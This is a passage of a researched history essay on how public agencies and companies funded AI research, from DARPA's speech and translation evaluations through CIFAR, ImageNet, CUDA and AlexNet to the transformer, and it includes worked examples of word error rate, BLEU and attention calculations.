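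DARPA became seriously interested in neural networks in 1987, a year after Rumelhart's paper. Nearly 2,000 people attended a conference in San Diego that summer, and DARPA received almost 300 responses when it invited position papers. It then commissioned a national review, directed by Bernard Widrow of Stanford, who had developed his own learning rule at about the same time as Rosenblatt. Barto, Sutton and Ronald Williams, Rumelhart's co-author, all served on the review's panels. Many of the review's advisers therefore stood to gain from a new program. The panels also heard from skeptics, including Minsky.

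MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) shows how little money the field had. Federal agencies had begun to fund it "at low levels", and companies were using their own money. Some company researchers met at lunch or after work because neural networks were not part of their jobs. The panels heard about 77 applications, but only four were in regular use, all on personal computers. One, a device with a single artificial neuron, stabilized voice signals in nearly every long-distance telephone system. The study warned that without better hardware the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness".

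The study recommended more than $400 million over eight years, according to The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*. In November 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* reported that DARPA would spend $33 million over 17 months and then decide whether to continue. This was about $23 million a year, less than half the recommended rate and about 3 percent of the agency's 1989 budget of $786 million, according to the *Amended FY 1988/1989 Biennial Budget RDT&E Descriptive Summary*.

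According to The Scientist's *Funding Briefs*, DARPA planned to test neural networks on sonar signals, continuous speech and the recognition of military targets, and to compare their speed, accuracy and cost with those of standard statistical methods. These tests were sensible for a military agency, but they favored uses that would work soon, and neural networks in 1988 lacked the data and computing power that later made them so effective.

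By then companies had stopped waiting for the government. More than 100 were working on neural networks, including IBM, AT&T and Fujitsu, according to a late-1980s article reprinted in Popular Science's *From the archives*. DARPA, the main US funder of symbolic AI, had so far contributed little to the methods that would replace that approach. Its best-known contribution to them was helping to fund Carnegie Mellon's ALVINN.

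ARPA could probably have sped up neural network research by giving Rosenblatt a large grant in the 1960s, although he would still have lacked a good way to train several layers. By the 1980s no agency could easily have stopped the research the way federal agencies had nearly stopped American machine translation. A researcher whom one sponsor refused could try a foundation, a telephone company or another country's research council. If ONR had turned Rumelhart down, the System Development Foundation might still have paid for his paper, and Parker and LeCun had their own versions of backpropagation.

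## 1971 to 2014: speech, translation and government-run tests

In speech recognition and translation, DARPA influenced researchers through common tests as well as grants. Companies and foreign universities that it didn't fund began working on the problems it had chosen. DARPA adopted common tests after a dispute over how to score an earlier program.

### The Speech Understanding Research program

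In the 1950s researchers at Bell Laboratories built systems that could recognize single spoken digits. Lawrence Roberts, who ran IPTO, wanted a system that could follow continuous speech from anyone, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. A National Academy of Sciences committee advised him against it. Its chairman, John Pierce, had also led the ALPAC review of machine translation. In 1969 he had compared the attraction of speech recognition to that of schemes for "turning water into gasoline". Roberts's own advisers, including Allen Newell and J.C.R. Licklider, suggested a less ambitious system that would handle 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people.

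Roberts started the program in 1971 and committed $3 million a year for five years, according to the National Research Council. That was about a tenth of IPTO's typical budget in the 1970s. The main groups were at Carnegie Mellon, SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the System Development Corporation and Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research company in Massachusetts.

Raj Reddy led the work at Carnegie Mellon. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* compares the targets with the results of HARPY, his group's most successful system. The targets were to misunderstand fewer than 10 percent of sentences and to use about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech. In September 1976 HARPY handled 1,011 words, misunderstood 5 percent of requests for documents and needed about a tenth of the computing allowed. Reddy called the research program a rare case of a five-year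 prediction in AI that came true on time and within budget.

Some of DARPA's managers thought the program had failed. Nobody had settled the details of the tests at the start, so a group could greatly lower its error rate by choosing a simpler grammar. Hearsay-II, another Carnegie Mellon system, got 16 percent of sentences wrong with HARPY's grammar, which allowed few kinds of sentence, and 42 percent wrong with a more complex grammar and the same vocabulary. The system that SRI and the System Development Corporation built together was never tested.

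DARPA ended the program in 1976 without the second five years that Roberts had planned. Licklider later said that it had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". Other observers blamed DARPA for setting short-term goals too early in an undeveloped field. HARPY seems to have met the goals as written, so the lack of agreed scoring rules probably did more harm than the goals.

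### Hidden Markov models, IBM and Dragon Systems

HARPY borrowed from DRAGON, a system that James Baker had demonstrated at Carnegie Mellon in April 1974. He and Janet Baker had moved there from Rockefeller University, which had neither speech experts nor suitable computers. The Bakers relied on statistics, while most other groups were trying to give their programs knowledge of English grammar and of what a speaker was likely to mean.

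Their method used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of states, each roughly a part of a sound. The model assigns probabilities to the moves between states and to the short stretch of audio each state produces. The states are "hidden" because the computer receives only the audio, and it looks for the sequence of states most likely to have produced that audio. It can learn the probabilities from recordings and transcripts, without anyone marking where each sound begins and ends.

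The program applies the same principle to whole sentences, picking the words W that maximize P(audio | W) × P(W). This combines how well the words fit the audio with how likely anyone is to say them. Suppose a recording could be "the sheep ate" or "the ship ate", and the two nouns are equally common. The audio fits "ship" slightly better, with a probability of 0.05 against 0.04 for "sheep". But in the text used for training, "ate" follows "sheep" once in 100 times and "ship" only once in 2,000. Multiplying gives 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004 for "sheep" and 0.05 × 0.0005 = 0.000025 for "ship", so the program chooses "sheep".

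Linguists objected that no human language works like a Markov process, in which only the present state affects what comes next. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014), in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, reply that the method doesn't assume language works this way. The designer can add states to keep track of anything earlier in the sentence that matters.

The National Research Council credits the theory to L.E. Baum and J.A. Eagon of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon, so defense money supported both the theory and Baker's system. DRAGON got 51 percent of sentences wrong across a range of tasks, compared with 69 percent for Carnegie Mellon's first system, but was five to ten times slower. HARPY kept DRAGON's single network of allowed pronunciations but dropped the probabilities of moving between states. It saved time by following only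 the most promising paths.

IBM did more to keep the statistical approach alive. Frederick Jelinek headed its speech recognition group from 1972 to 1993, according to Johns Hopkins University, where he later worked. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek (2009) recalls that he had previously led an information theory group at Cornell. His team at IBM developed models that predict each word from the one or two before it. IBM had started this work before the Bakers joined in 1975 and continued it for 17 years after DARPA's program ended, so DARPA was replaceable as a funder by 1976.

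At IBM the Bakers built a system with a 1,000-word vocabulary that took about an hour to decode one sentence. They wanted to sell something simpler sooner, so they left in 1979 and founded Dragon Systems in 1982. The company got through its early years on custom projects, simple products and government contracts, including a series from DARPA that began in 1986. In 1997 it released Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which had a 23,000-word vocabulary and let people dictate without pausing between words. IBM released a competing product within weeks. Huang and his co-authors, who include James Baker, credit Dragon's success less to better algorithms than to years of simplifying algorithms to run on ordinary desktop computers.

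### How DARPA's shared evaluations worked

DARPA began funding speech recognition on a large scale again in 1984, as part of Strategic Computing. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history based partly on 45 interviews, traces the new speech recognition tests to Allen Sears, a DARPA program manager with a small budget. In 1985 he proposed a contest to show the agency what it was getting for its money. Charles Wayne, who had just come from the National Security Agency, organized the first contest in 1987.

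A shared evaluation of this kind has five steps:

1. The sponsor chooses a task and pays for a collection of examples with correct answers. The first contests used recordings of people reading questions about Navy ships, with transcripts.
2. Every group trains its system on the same part of the collection.
3. The organizers keep the rest hidden until the test. They then give out the recordings without the transcripts, and each group returns what its system heard.
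4. A neutral body scores all the answers in the same way. For DARPA this was the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
5. The groups meet to compare scores and explain their methods, and the sponsor repeats the test, usually about once a year.

The usual score was the word error rate, which adds up the wrong, missing and extra words and divides by the number of words spoken. If someone says "show me all ships in the gulf" and the system transcribes "show me ships in a gulf", it has missed one word and got another wrong, so its error rate is 2/7, or 29 percent. Scores like this measured only performance, unlike the safety tests governments now run on advanced AI models.

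In 1987 a hidden Markov system from BBN narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical system won easily. Carnegie Mellon was already working on both approaches. Its 1987 Sphinx system used hidden Markov models and could recognize speech from people whose voices it had not been trained on. A later version had the best score in DARPA's 1992 tests.

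AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI also took part in the tests, although DARPA was not paying all the participants. They probably joined because the data were good and a high ranking impressed other researchers. DARPA therefore influenced research well beyond its own contractors, for little more than the cost of the data and scoring. As systems improved, the tests moved from read sentences to news broadcasts and then to telephone conversations, and researchers shifted their work to match.

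One speech researcher complained that the government-run tests were "like being in first grade again". But *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) argues that no other sort of program could have won funding in the United States at the time. This is plausible, because DARPA had just been through a dispute about whether its money had produced anything.

### Whether the tests narrowed research

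The National Research Council says the annual tests spread successful methods quickly but may have narrowed the range of methods groups tried. Critics saw the tests as part of DARPA's move away from basic research.

Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 language researchers for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*. Older ones remembered "patient money" from DARPA that came without required results. One said this changed under Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001 and whose attitude was "show me the metrics". Some regretted that ideas which scored badly at first lost their funding, citing neural networks before 2011. Others said comparing results had brought people together and helped the field drop methods that were elegant but didn't work well.

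The critics' best evidence is speech recognition, where nearly all the leading systems from the late 1980s until about 2010 were variations on the hidden Markov model. But the wider field of machine learning used similar tests in those years without settling on one method. Koch and Peterson counted papers from 1993 to 2018 and found several methods competing until about 2013, when research on neural networks rose sharply and work on the others stayed flat. Shared tests alone don't seem to narrow a field, but they do when one method has a clear lead, because improving that method is then the safest way to publish.

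### The Penn Treebank and the Linguistic Data Consortium

The tests also left behind data that researchers used for decades. Linguists at the University of Pennsylvania built the Penn Treebank, a collection of more than 4.5 million words of American English. They marked each word's part of speech and, for much of the text, drew a tree showing how the words in each sentence fit together. One researcher whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed recalled that "the climb started" after the treebank's release in 1993, as groups competed to produce the same trees automatically. The project's acknowledgements list DARPA, the Air Force and the Army as funders, with seed money from General Electric.

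The Linguistic Data Consortium began at the same university in 1992 with a DARPA grant, and the NSF later supported it too. It collects recordings and texts and distributes them to its members, so each laboratory doesn't have to make its own. In Communications of the ACM, Kathleen McKeown calls the students trained on NSF grants perhaps the agency's most important legacy in language research.

### IBM's statistical translation

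Members of IBM's speech group applied the same statistics to translation, treating a French sentence as a distorted version of an English one. To translate a French sentence F, their program looked for the English sentence E that maximized P(F | E) × P(E). The first factor measured how likely E was to produce F, and the second how natural E was as English. The program learned both from text, so nobody had to write grammar rules or a dictionary.

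In a 1990 paper, Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM tested the method on 73 French sentences and judged 48 percent of the translations acceptable. IBM paid for the research. The training text came from the debates of the Canadian parliament, which are published in English and French and translated at taxpayers' expense. DARPA helped fund IBM's translation system in the early 1990s and gave Dragon Systems a translation contract in 1991, 25 years after the ALPAC report.

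### The BLEU score

Translations are harder to score than transcripts because a sentence can have many good translations. DARPA's first translation tests relied on human judges, who were slow and expensive. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM published BLEU, a score that a computer could calculate in seconds. They acknowledged partial support from DARPA, under a contract supervised by a Navy command, so both IBM and the US government funded BLEU.

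BLEU measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with one or more human reference translations. For example, if the reference is "the committee approved the new budget late on Monday night" and a program produces "the committee approved a budget late on Monday night", the two share sequences such as "the committee approved" and "late on Monday night".

| Length of sequence | Sequences in the program's translation | Also in the reference | Share |
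|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 9 | 8 | 0.889 |
| 2 words | 8 | 6 | 0.750 |
| 3 words | 7 | 4 | 0.571 |
| 4 words | 6 | 2 | 0.333 |

Multiplying the four shares and taking the fourth root gives 0.597. BLEU also penalizes translations that are shorter than the reference, because very short ones could otherwise score well by leaving out anything difficult. The program wrote 9 words and the reference has 10, so the penalty is e^(1 − 10/9), or 0.895. The final score is 0.597 × 0.895 = 0.53, which researchers often write as 53.

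BLEU's obvious weakness is that a wrong translation can score highly. "The committee rejected the new budget late on Monday night" means the opposite of the reference but scores 0.71, because only one word differs. Such cases matter less in a test of thousands of sentences, where the score agreed with human judges well enough to be useful. BLEU also changed how people worked, because a group could try an idea and learn the same day whether its score had gone up.

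NIST used BLEU in its annual translation tests for DARPA. The tests had a clear intelligence purpose. In a 2002 speech published as *Human Language Technology*, Wayne said that two DARPA language programs, TIDES and EARS, were meant to use language "to find out what is going on in the world". The first-year targets for their successor, GALE, were 75 percent accuracy in translating text and 65 percent for speech, rising to 95 percent within five years, according to Olive (2006), a DARPA presentation. By the end of the program, the error rate for translating unstructured Arabic audio had dropped from 35 percent to 10 percent, according to the military communications association AFCEA. If the two measures are comparable, GALE missed its final target but removed more than two-thirds of the errors.

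### The European translation tests

DARPA's tests concentrated on Arabic and Chinese. European governments needed translation among their own languages, and the European Parliament published its debates in all of them. Philipp Koehn turned the debates into Europarl, a free collection of matching texts in 11 languages for researchers.

Europarl supplied much of the data for the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT), which has run translation tests every year since 2006. Human judges ranked the systems, and the organizers also reported automatic scores such as BLEU. The European Commission supported the tests through a series of research projects, starting with EuroMatrix. The organizers of the 2007 test thanked both EuroMatrix and GALE, so European and American public money went into the same contest.

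Researchers went on using these tests to measure the methods that replaced statistical translation. "Attention Is All You Need", Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, gave its main results as BLEU scores on the 2014 WMT test and used the Penn Treebank for a second experiment.

### Tests, data and faster computers

Koch and Peterson argue that government-run tests provided "the perfect soil" for deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. The tests rewarded accuracy above everything else, and large neural networks were more accurate than their rivals but harder to explain or analyze mathematically. A field that judged methods by their theory might have been slower to accept them. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of the argument, adds that neural networks in turn made researchers depend even more on test scores, because nobody could easily explain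 how the networks worked.

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* also treats the success of deep learning as a triumph for shared tests, but calls it surprising that the tests worked. Statisticians advise keeping test data hidden, as DARPA did, because people who can check their scores repeatedly may end up fitting their systems to the test. Machine learning researchers later put many test sets online for anyone to use, but progress continued.

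The opposing view is that deep learning won because data and computing power grew, regardless of who ran the tests. Koch and Peterson accept much of this, and write that deep learning took over "not because of any major intellectual advancement" but because it made the best use of data and computing power. Huang and colleagues likewise name statistical learning, supported by computing power and huge amounts of training data, as the main force behind progress in speech recognition. Wayne had reason to emphasize the tests, but even his history with the linguist Mark Liberman, as summarized by AAAI, the American AI association, credits growing data and faster computers alongside DARPA's targets, steady funding and common tasks.

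The two explanations overlap, because the tests were a main source of shared data until the web grew large. When deep networks began to beat older speech systems around 2011, one of the main benchmarks was Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone conversations that Texas Instruments had collected for DARPA about 20 years earlier. At first the networks replaced only one part of a hidden Markov system, so researchers could keep using the rest of what the field had built.

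Faster chips would probably have made neural networks successful without any government test. But without common tests, their supporters would have had more trouble convincing skeptics. In image recognition, skeptics changed their minds very quickly after the ImageNet contest of 2012. The tests therefore probably led researchers to accept deep learning some years sooner, though it is unclear from the record how many. They may also have delayed acceptance earlier, when neural networks scored badly and lost support.

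DARPA's tests gave it influence only as long as researchers needed its data and cared about its rankings. By 2014 the best speech systems were learning from queries that people typed and spoke into search engines, and the search companies did not have to share this data. Kenneth Church, who credited Wayne with restarting the field and later worked for the Chinese search company Baidu, told Koch and Peterson that "NIST no longer matters".

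## 2004 to 2013: who paid for deep learning

In 2012 a neural network now known as AlexNet won the ImageNet image recognition contest by such a wide margin that many researchers who had dismissed neural networks began to use them. Its success depended on research into training networks with many layers, on more than a million labeled photographs, and on graphics chips that could do hundreds of calculations at once. Nobody had planned to combine these. Canadian public money supported much of the training research, and people who bought hardware for video games paid for the chips. The photographs came from a Princeton project funded partly by grants from technology companies.

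### Hinton's move to Canada

Geoffrey Hinton moved from Carnegie Mellon to the University of Toronto in 1987. According to Toronto Life, Hinton was a socialist who objected to President Reagan's policy in Central America and disliked the Defense Department's role as the main funder of American AI research. The Canadian Encyclopedia adds that he thought AI should not be used in combat. He had worked with military money before, when the Office of Naval Research helped pay for the 1986 backpropagation paper.

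The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which is funded by governments and private donors, made AI and robotics the subject of its first program. It offered Hinton a fellowship that left him time for research alongside his teaching, and he told CIFAR that this was part of the reason he came to Canada. In an interview with Global News, he said that Canada gave "not very much money" for basic research but let researchers follow their curiosity.

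Canada's federal science council, NSERC, also supported Hinton, according to *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024). By 1992 he was CIFAR's Noranda Fellow, a title that suggests the mining company Noranda was paying for part of his time. He spent 1998 to 2001 in London, setting up a research unit with money from the Gatsby Charitable Foundation, and then returned to Toronto.

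### CIFAR's program and the 2006 training method

By the early 2000s most machine learning researchers preferred support vector machines and other methods with firmer mathematical foundations than neural networks. In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and others proposed a CIFAR program on how brains and machines learn to see. About 15 of them met in a Vancouver hotel with Mel Silverman, a physician who advised CIFAR on which programs to approve. Silverman persuaded the institute to commit about $10 million over ten years, presumably in Canadian dollars.

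Hinton led the program for its first decade. Yann LeCun, by then at New York University, and Andrew Ng of Stanford were early members. In 2005 the program held a week-long summer school in Toronto for 28 participants. Sandusky reports that the schools that followed it have trained more than 2,700 people. CIFAR has renewed the program four times, most recently in 2025, according to CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains*.

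In 2006, Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published the best-known result of these years, a way of training networks with many layers. Backpropagation had worked poorly on such networks, partly because the error signal weakened as it passed back through them. The new method trained one layer at a time, starting at the bottom, and needed no labels until the end.

Each layer was a simplified Boltzmann machine, in which units connected only to units in the neighboring layer. When the network received a picture, the input units v switched on some of the hidden units h, which then produced a reconstruction of the picture. Each weight changed by ε(⟨vh⟩picture − ⟨vh⟩reconstruction), where ε set the step size and the brackets measured how often the two units were on together. This strengthened combinations that occurred in real pictures and weakened those that occurred only in reconstructions.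 Once a layer could reconstruct its input well, its hidden units supplied the input for the next layer. The finished network misread 1.25 percent of the handwritten digits in a standard test, compared with 1.4 percent for a good support vector machine.

Hinton and his colleagues thanked NSERC, the Gatsby foundation and two Canadian public funds that pay for research equipment. Hinton also held a federally funded Canada Research Chair. CIFAR was one of at least six sources of support, all wholly or partly public except the Gatsby foundation.

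### Whether CIFAR rescued neural networks

CIFAR's neural network program cost about $1 million a year. Split equally among the 15 people at the Vancouver meeting, that would have been roughly $67,000 each, which might have paid for a junior researcher and some travel, but not a laboratory. A few years later, American agencies were giving individual researchers more than that, although popular histories describe CIFAR as almost the only organization willing to fund neural network research after 2004.

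| Funder | Recipient | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR | The whole program | About $10 million | Ten years from 2004 | $1 million |
| DARPA | LeCun and Rob Fergus | $2 million | Four years from 2010 | $500,000 |
| US Navy | Fei-Fei Li | $1,335,000 | 2010–2013 | $445,000 |
| DARPA | Fei-Fei Li | $1,155,000 | 2010–2015 | $239,000 |
| NSF | Fei-Fei Li | $548,795 | 2009–2013 | $137,000 |

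The figures for Fei-Fei Li, whose team built ImageNet, come from her CV (Li, 2011). She was not working on neural networks, so the figures show how much money an early-career computer vision researcher could raise for more conventional work.

The award to LeCun and Fergus, reported by Wired (2010), came from a DARPA program called Deep Learning. *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020) dates the program to 2009, while DARPA's *Deep Learning* (2020) gives 2010. The agency may have invited proposals in 2009 and signed contracts in 2010. It funded researchers at Stanford, New York University, Berkeley, Pennsylvania State University and the University of Montreal, so three of CIFAR's best-known members, LeCun, Ng and Bengio, worked at universities that received the money. LeCun's group had worked on an earlier DARPA program for off-road robots.

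DARPA wanted software to help analysts sort through surveillance images and text. Its research program aimed to find patterns in large amounts of unlabeled data, so that systems would need far fewer labeled examples. An early success, a Stanford system that could analyze both photographs and sentences, won an award at a 2011 conference. Alspector and Dietterich write that DARPA's investment "bore fruit after the 2012 ImageNet result". But AlexNet, which produced that result, succeeded by using more than a million labeled pictures, whereas DARPA had hoped to reduce the need for labels.

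AlexNet also skipped the layer-by-layer training of 2006 and used ordinary backpropagation from the start, as most deep learning has since. The 2006 method therefore fails the strictest test of upstream funding, because the later work did not depend on it. Early deep learning systems for speech did use it, but it mattered mainly because it persuaded researchers that deep networks were worth another try.

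CIFAR's money probably helped neural networks more than its size suggests, though it does not seem to have rescued them. The 2004 program brought together researchers who were scattered across several countries and had trouble publishing their papers. The 1987 fellowship may have mattered more, because it helped bring Hinton to Toronto, where his students later built AlexNet. He had political reasons for not wanting the most obvious American alternative.

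### Who paid for ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li joined Princeton as an assistant professor in January 2007 and soon began to plan a collection of pictures far larger than any that had been used to train a vision program. She took its categories from WordNet, a Princeton database that groups English words by meaning. *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind* (Schwarz, 2025) reports that she learned about WordNet from Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist in the next office. Li had limited resources, and few colleagues saw the point of the project, but Kai Li, a senior professor of computer systems and no relation, supported it.

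Finding pictures on the web was easy, but people had to check them. Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, estimate that this would have taken 19 years of work without a break. They assumed 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidate pictures for each, three people to check every picture and a speed of two pictures a second, which gives 40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2, or 600 million seconds.

Li first planned to hire Princeton undergraduates to label the pictures. She then found Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for short tasks, and about 49,000 workers from 167 countries did the labeling there between 2007 and 2010. Even so, Li recalls in her memoir that the laboratory spent two years "on the knife-edge of our finances". Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes the passage.

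The NSF's *Decoding the Visual World* describes Fei-Fei Li as "supported by an NSF Faculty Early Career Development award" when her team launched ImageNet in 2009. Her CV shows that the award began in July 2009, a month after the team presented ImageNet at a conference in Miami, so it can't have paid for the work before then. In the conference paper, she thanked only Microsoft and Google for research grants. Kai Li thanked the NSF for a different grant, along with Google, Intel, Microsoft and Yahoo, and two of the other authors had fellowships. None of them stated how much of this money went to ImageNet.

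The career award could still have helped ImageNet grow after its launch, from just over 3 million pictures to more than 14 million by 2010. However, the award's title refers to recognizing events and understanding whole scenes, and Fei-Fei Li may have spent most of the money on that. The NSF would have a stronger case if it cited Kai Li's grant, or the fellowship that helped pay for Fei-Fei Li's graduate studies from 1999 to 2002.

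Li received larger public grants once ImageNet existed. Her CV lists five awards from defense and intelligence agencies that began in 2010 and totaled $5.7 million, although she shared at least one of them. None of the award titles mentions ImageNet. American agencies funded research on recognizing people and objects, but Li built most of the first version of her dataset without that money.

Li's team started an annual contest in 2010 to get people to use ImageNet. It was a shared evaluation like the ones DARPA ran for speech. The contest used 1,000 of ImageNet's categories and ran alongside an older European contest, PASCAL VOC, which had European Union funding. Entries fell from 35 in the first year to 29 in the second. The winners in both years used support vector machines, and Li began to wonder whether the critics had been right.

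### Nvidia's chips, CUDA and Brook

An ordinary processor does most of its calculations in sequence. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has hundreds of simpler units that work at the same time, each handling a different part of the picture on a screen. Nvidia developed its GPUs for computer games, and the sales paid for better ones.

Neural networks need the same kind of parallel arithmetic. A layer where 4,096 units each receive signals from 4,096 others requires about 16.8 million multiplications for every picture. No multiplication depends on the result of another, so a GPU can divide them among its processors. But early GPUs were difficult to use for anything except graphics, because a programmer had to write each calculation as an instruction to draw something.

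In the early 2000s Ian Buck and colleagues at Stanford made it much easier to use GPUs for general computing by developing a programming language called Brook. Programmers wrote a short function, and Brook applied it to a long stream of data on the GPU. DARPA, the Energy Department and companies including Nvidia and its rival ATI supported the project. Buck then joined Nvidia and led the development of CUDA, its system for general computing on GPUs, which the company announced in 2006.

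Public money therefore contributed to CUDA through an identifiable project and person, so the claim of upstream public funding is stronger here than in most cases. But the government paid only a small share of the cost. Nvidia redesigned its chips to support CUDA and kept paying for it when few customers were interested. Understanding AI quotes a podcast host who says the company spent "many billions" on an obscure corner of scientific computing. Nvidia's share price fell 70 percent by the end of 2008, partly because of the financial crisis, and CUDA downloads declined for three years after 2009.

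Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expected scientists to use CUDA for work such as weather simulation and oil exploration. Neural network researchers found it on their own. In 2009 Hinton's group used CUDA to train a network for speech recognition, and Hinton told about a thousand researchers at a conference that they should buy Nvidia's cards. He then asked Nvidia for a free card, and the company refused.

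GPUs would almost certainly have improved without government research projects, because the games market was large and competitive. Microsoft researchers had also trained a convolutional network on a graphics card by 2006, before CUDA was available. Brook probably made GPUs practical for university researchers sooner, and CUDA made it feasible for two students to train a very large network on gaming cards.

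### AlexNet

For the 2012 contest, Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever built AlexNet, a convolutional network similar in design to the ones LeCun had developed at Bell Laboratories. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes it as having five convolutional layers followed by three in which every unit received signals from the whole layer below. The network had about 60 million weights, a thousand times as many as a document-reading network that LeCun published in 1998.

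Krizhevsky and Sutskever used a simpler function in each unit, which left a positive total unchanged and turned a negative one into zero. Unlike the S-shaped function used in 1986, it passed the error signal back through an active unit at full strength, so even the lowest layers could learn quickly.

A network this large can memorize its training pictures and then fail on new ones, a problem known as overfitting. To reduce it, the Toronto group trained the network on random patches of 224 by 224 pixels, cut from pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, and on mirror images of the patches. This gave them about 2,000 slightly different versions of each picture.

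They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in a layer each time the network trains on a picture. A unit then can't rely on any other particular unit and has to learn something useful by itself. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) reports that adding two large, fully connected layers to an ImageNet network made the results worse without dropout and much better with it.

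Training the network took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming cards that cost about $500 each at launch. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so Krizhevsky split the network between them.

In the contest, an answer counted as correct if the right label was among a program's five best guesses. Trained on only the 1.2 million pictures that the organizers supplied, AlexNet had an error rate of 16.4 percent, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). That was almost 10 points better than the runner-up's 26.2 percent, while less than one point separated the teams in second, third and fourth place. Many accounts give AlexNet's error rate as 15.3 percent, which it achieved with extra training pictures from outside the contest. By 2014 the best error rate was 6.7 percent.

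The AlexNet paper names no funder. Hinton's group thanked NSERC, Google and Microsoft Research in its work on dropout the same year, and Hinton's salary came from the University of Toronto, a public university. The direct funding was therefore mostly Canadian and public, with some help from American companies. This was normal at the time. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, examined 173 notable AI models and found that universities still produced most of the leading ones in about 2012.

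Someone else would probably have produced a similar result within a few years. Researchers at IDSIA, Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, had already trained convolutional networks on GPUs and won contests in recognizing Chinese handwriting and traffic signs in 2011. Those contests were smaller and attracted less attention. ImageNet would have been harder to replace in 2012, because no other public collection of pictures with hand-checked labels was nearly as large.

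### Speech recognition and the first acquisitions

Technology companies had started using deep learning before AlexNet, mainly for speech. Microsoft brought Hinton and two of his students to its laboratory near Seattle to work with its speech researchers. In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft reported that a deep network had cut the word error rate on recorded telephone calls from 27.4 percent to 18.5 percent. Another of Hinton's students helped bring the method to Google, which began using it for voice search on Android phones in 2012. The companies paid for this work themselves but relied on methods and students that Canadian grants had supported.

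Google also had its own large deep learning project, which Andrew Ng had helped start in 2011. The next year, the group used 16,000 processor cores to train a network on 10 million images from YouTube videos, and one of the network's units learned to respond to cats without any labels. The Toronto students had far less computing power, but they trained on labeled data and used chips that suited the task.

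After the contest, Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever formed a company, DNNresearch, which had no products and no other employees. They auctioned it, and Google, Microsoft, the Chinese search company Baidu and the young London company DeepMind bid. Google won with an offer of $44 million and completed the purchase in 2013. It paid mostly to employ the three researchers, and the price was more than four times what CIFAR had committed to its entire program over ten years. Hinton kept his post in Toronto while working for Google, and in December 2013 Facebook hired LeCun on similar terms to run a new AI laboratory.

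DeepMind, founded in 2010, raised its money from private investors, including Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2013 DeepMind showed that a single design could learn to play several Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. The program combined a convolutional network with reinforcement learning, and the company trained it on test software from the University of Alberta, a public university. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had earned his doctorate at IDSIA. Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported £400 million.

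## 2014 to 2017: who paid for each part of the transformer

The 2017 transformer paper had eight authors, all at Google, but its design came largely from methods that other groups had recently published. Public agencies, mostly Canadian and European, had helped pay for six of the eight main parts, and companies had supported at least six.

### How a transformer processes a sentence

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which was designed for translation. Its encoder turns the original sentence into lists of numbers, and its decoder uses those lists to write the translation one word at a time.

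The program first replaces each word, or part of a word, with a learned list of 512 numbers. It adds a second list that marks the word's position, because nothing else in the encoder records word order. The results pass through six encoder layers. Each layer starts with attention, which updates every word's list using information from the other words. A small ordinary network then processes each list separately.

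Suppose the network is using the attention formula, softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, to update its numbers for "it" in the sentence "The glass fell and it broke". To keep the arithmetic short, the table below covers only three of the words and gives each key four numbers instead of the real model's 64. The query for "it" is (1, 2, 0, 1).

| Word | Key | Query times key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
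| glass | (2, 1, 0, 2) | 6 | 3 | 0.665 | (4, 0) |
| fell | (0, 1, 3, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.090 | (0, 2) |
| it | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.245 | (1, 1) |

The score for "glass" is 1×2 + 2×1 + 0×0 + 1×2, or 6, which becomes 3 after the division. Softmax then gives "glass" a weight of e³/(e³ + e¹ + e²), or 0.665. The output for "it" is the weighted average of the three values, (2.91, 0.42), and most of it comes from "glass". This helps in translation, because the French pronoun has to match the gender of the French word for glass.

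Dividing by √d keeps the weights from becoming too lopsided. Without it, "glass" would have a weight of 0.867 in this example, and longer keys make the problem worse. If the numbers in a query and a 64-number key are random with a variance of 1, their score before scaling has a standard deviation of 8. Softmax would then often give one word nearly all the weight, and the error signal used in training would almost vanish.

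Each layer runs eight of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with different learned queries, keys and values. In the trained network, two heads appeared to link the word "its" to the noun it referred to.

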